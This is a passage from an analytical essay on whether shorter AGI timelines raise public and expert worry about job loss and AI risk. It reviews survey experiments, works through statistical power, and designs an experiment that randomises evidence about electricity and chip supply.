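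*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), a paper in *The Journal of Politics*, found that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, according to its abstract. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. Taken together, the three timeline messages did raise concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they didn't change people's views on policy.

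UC Merced's news story, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is harder to interpret because it reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs and that only the 2060 message raised this worry significantly. These results don't show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. With about 610 people in each group, an increase of 0.13 standard deviations over the group with no timeline would be significant and an increase of 0.09 would not, but the difference between the two increases could easily be chance. The relevant comparison is the one in the abstract, between shorter and longer timelines.

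With groups of this size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between any two of them. It is therefore good evidence that *reading* a nearer date in a short text doesn't make Americans much more worried about jobs, but much weaker evidence about the effect of *believing* one. According to UC Merced, people who read about rapid development predicted automation only somewhat sooner, and the messages didn't meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur.

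To get from the effect of a message to the effect of a belief, researchers divide one change by another:

effect of each year = (change in worry) ÷ (years by which the message moved people's own dates)

If the message barely changes when people expect transformative AI, the result is useless, because almost any effect of timelines on worry would fit the data. Suppose that expecting transformative AI thirty years sooner makes people half a standard deviation more worried, a substantial effect. A message that moves people's dates by an average of only two years would then raise their worry by about 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment with 610 people in each group would have roughly a 9% chance of detecting that. An 80% chance would require about 14,000 people in each group.

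The division also assumes that the message affects worry only by changing the date readers expect. That is doubtful for the 2026 forecast, which people read in 2024. Some may have decided that the experts were exaggerating and trusted the rest of the text less. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption.

Their experiment was about job loss, and fear of unemployment may not respond to timelines in the same way as fear of catastrophe. A 50-year-old who expects automation in 2060 has little personal reason to worry because they will probably have retired by then. That reason is unrelated to how much time researchers have to make AI safe.

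The results may also depend on who takes part. Most members of the public have probably never compared the difficulty of controlling AGI with the time available, so changing their expected date may have little effect on their risk estimates. Experts are more likely to have made that comparison, so their risk estimates might respond more strongly if their dates changed. But their dates may be harder to change, since they will already know most of the evidence in a short text.

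Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany, most of whom saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. Randomly chosen participants who received scientific information about the likely effects on jobs became less concerned. The information didn't address when automation would happen, so the result isn't evidence about timelines. But participants' responses depended on their prior beliefs, which suggests that an experiment on timelines should record people's beliefs before trying to change them. Otherwise, an average change of zero could conceal one group that became more worried and another that became less so.

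### The missing experiment

To test the causal account properly, experimenters would recruit people who know something about AI, such as researchers from conference lists, and first ask for their AGI dates, risk estimates and main premises. They would then randomly assign participants to see different evidence about when AGI will arrive.

The evidence has to be true, and strong enough to change the minds of people who follow the subject. It should also affect when people expect AGI to arrive without affecting how dangerous they think it would be. Evidence about supplies of electricity and chips is a good candidate. One group could read the strongest argument that power stations and chip factories will expand quickly, and another the strongest argument that shortages will delay developers for years. Evidence about surprising new AI abilities would probably change people's timelines more, but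 it would also change their views of what harm AI could do to them.

A few days later, everyone would give a new AGI date and a new risk estimate for the thirty years after AGI arrives, and answer the questions about their premises again. If the group that read about shortages has come to think that AGI will be easier to control even if it arrives on the original date, the article has changed the group's views on control as well as its timeline. The supervolcano question would be useful here too, because neither article should affect the answers to it.

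The halving model gives a rough estimate of how many people the experiment would need. With a starting risk of 40% and a halving time of 20 years, a group that comes to expect AGI in 10 years should give an average risk estimate of about 28%, and a group that comes to expect it in 15 years should give about 24%. If estimates varied as much as they did among the safety leaders, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, the experiment would need about 450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

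The experiment would need far fewer people if it compared each person's answer with the one they gave at the start. If the first and second risk estimates had a correlation of 0.9, about 85 people in each group would be enough. Those numbers assume that everyone responds to the date. If half of the participants hold premises that make the date irrelevant, the average difference is half as large and the experiment needs four times as many people, or about 340 in each group even when it uses the earlier answers.

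Before the experiment begins, the researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results. If the two groups' dates barely differ at the end, the experiment has failed to create the difference it was meant to study and is not evidence for or against the causal account. If the dates are five years apart and the average risk estimates differ by four or five points in the expected direction, the account has strong support among people like these. If the dates have moved apart and the data rule out a difference of one point or more, timelines have very little average effect on risk estimates in that group. Ruling out a one-point difference would take several times as many participants as detecting a difference of four or five.

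Even a successful experiment would measure the effect only on people who change their timelines in response to evidence, so it would reveal nothing about someone like Kurzweil, who has given the same year since 1999.
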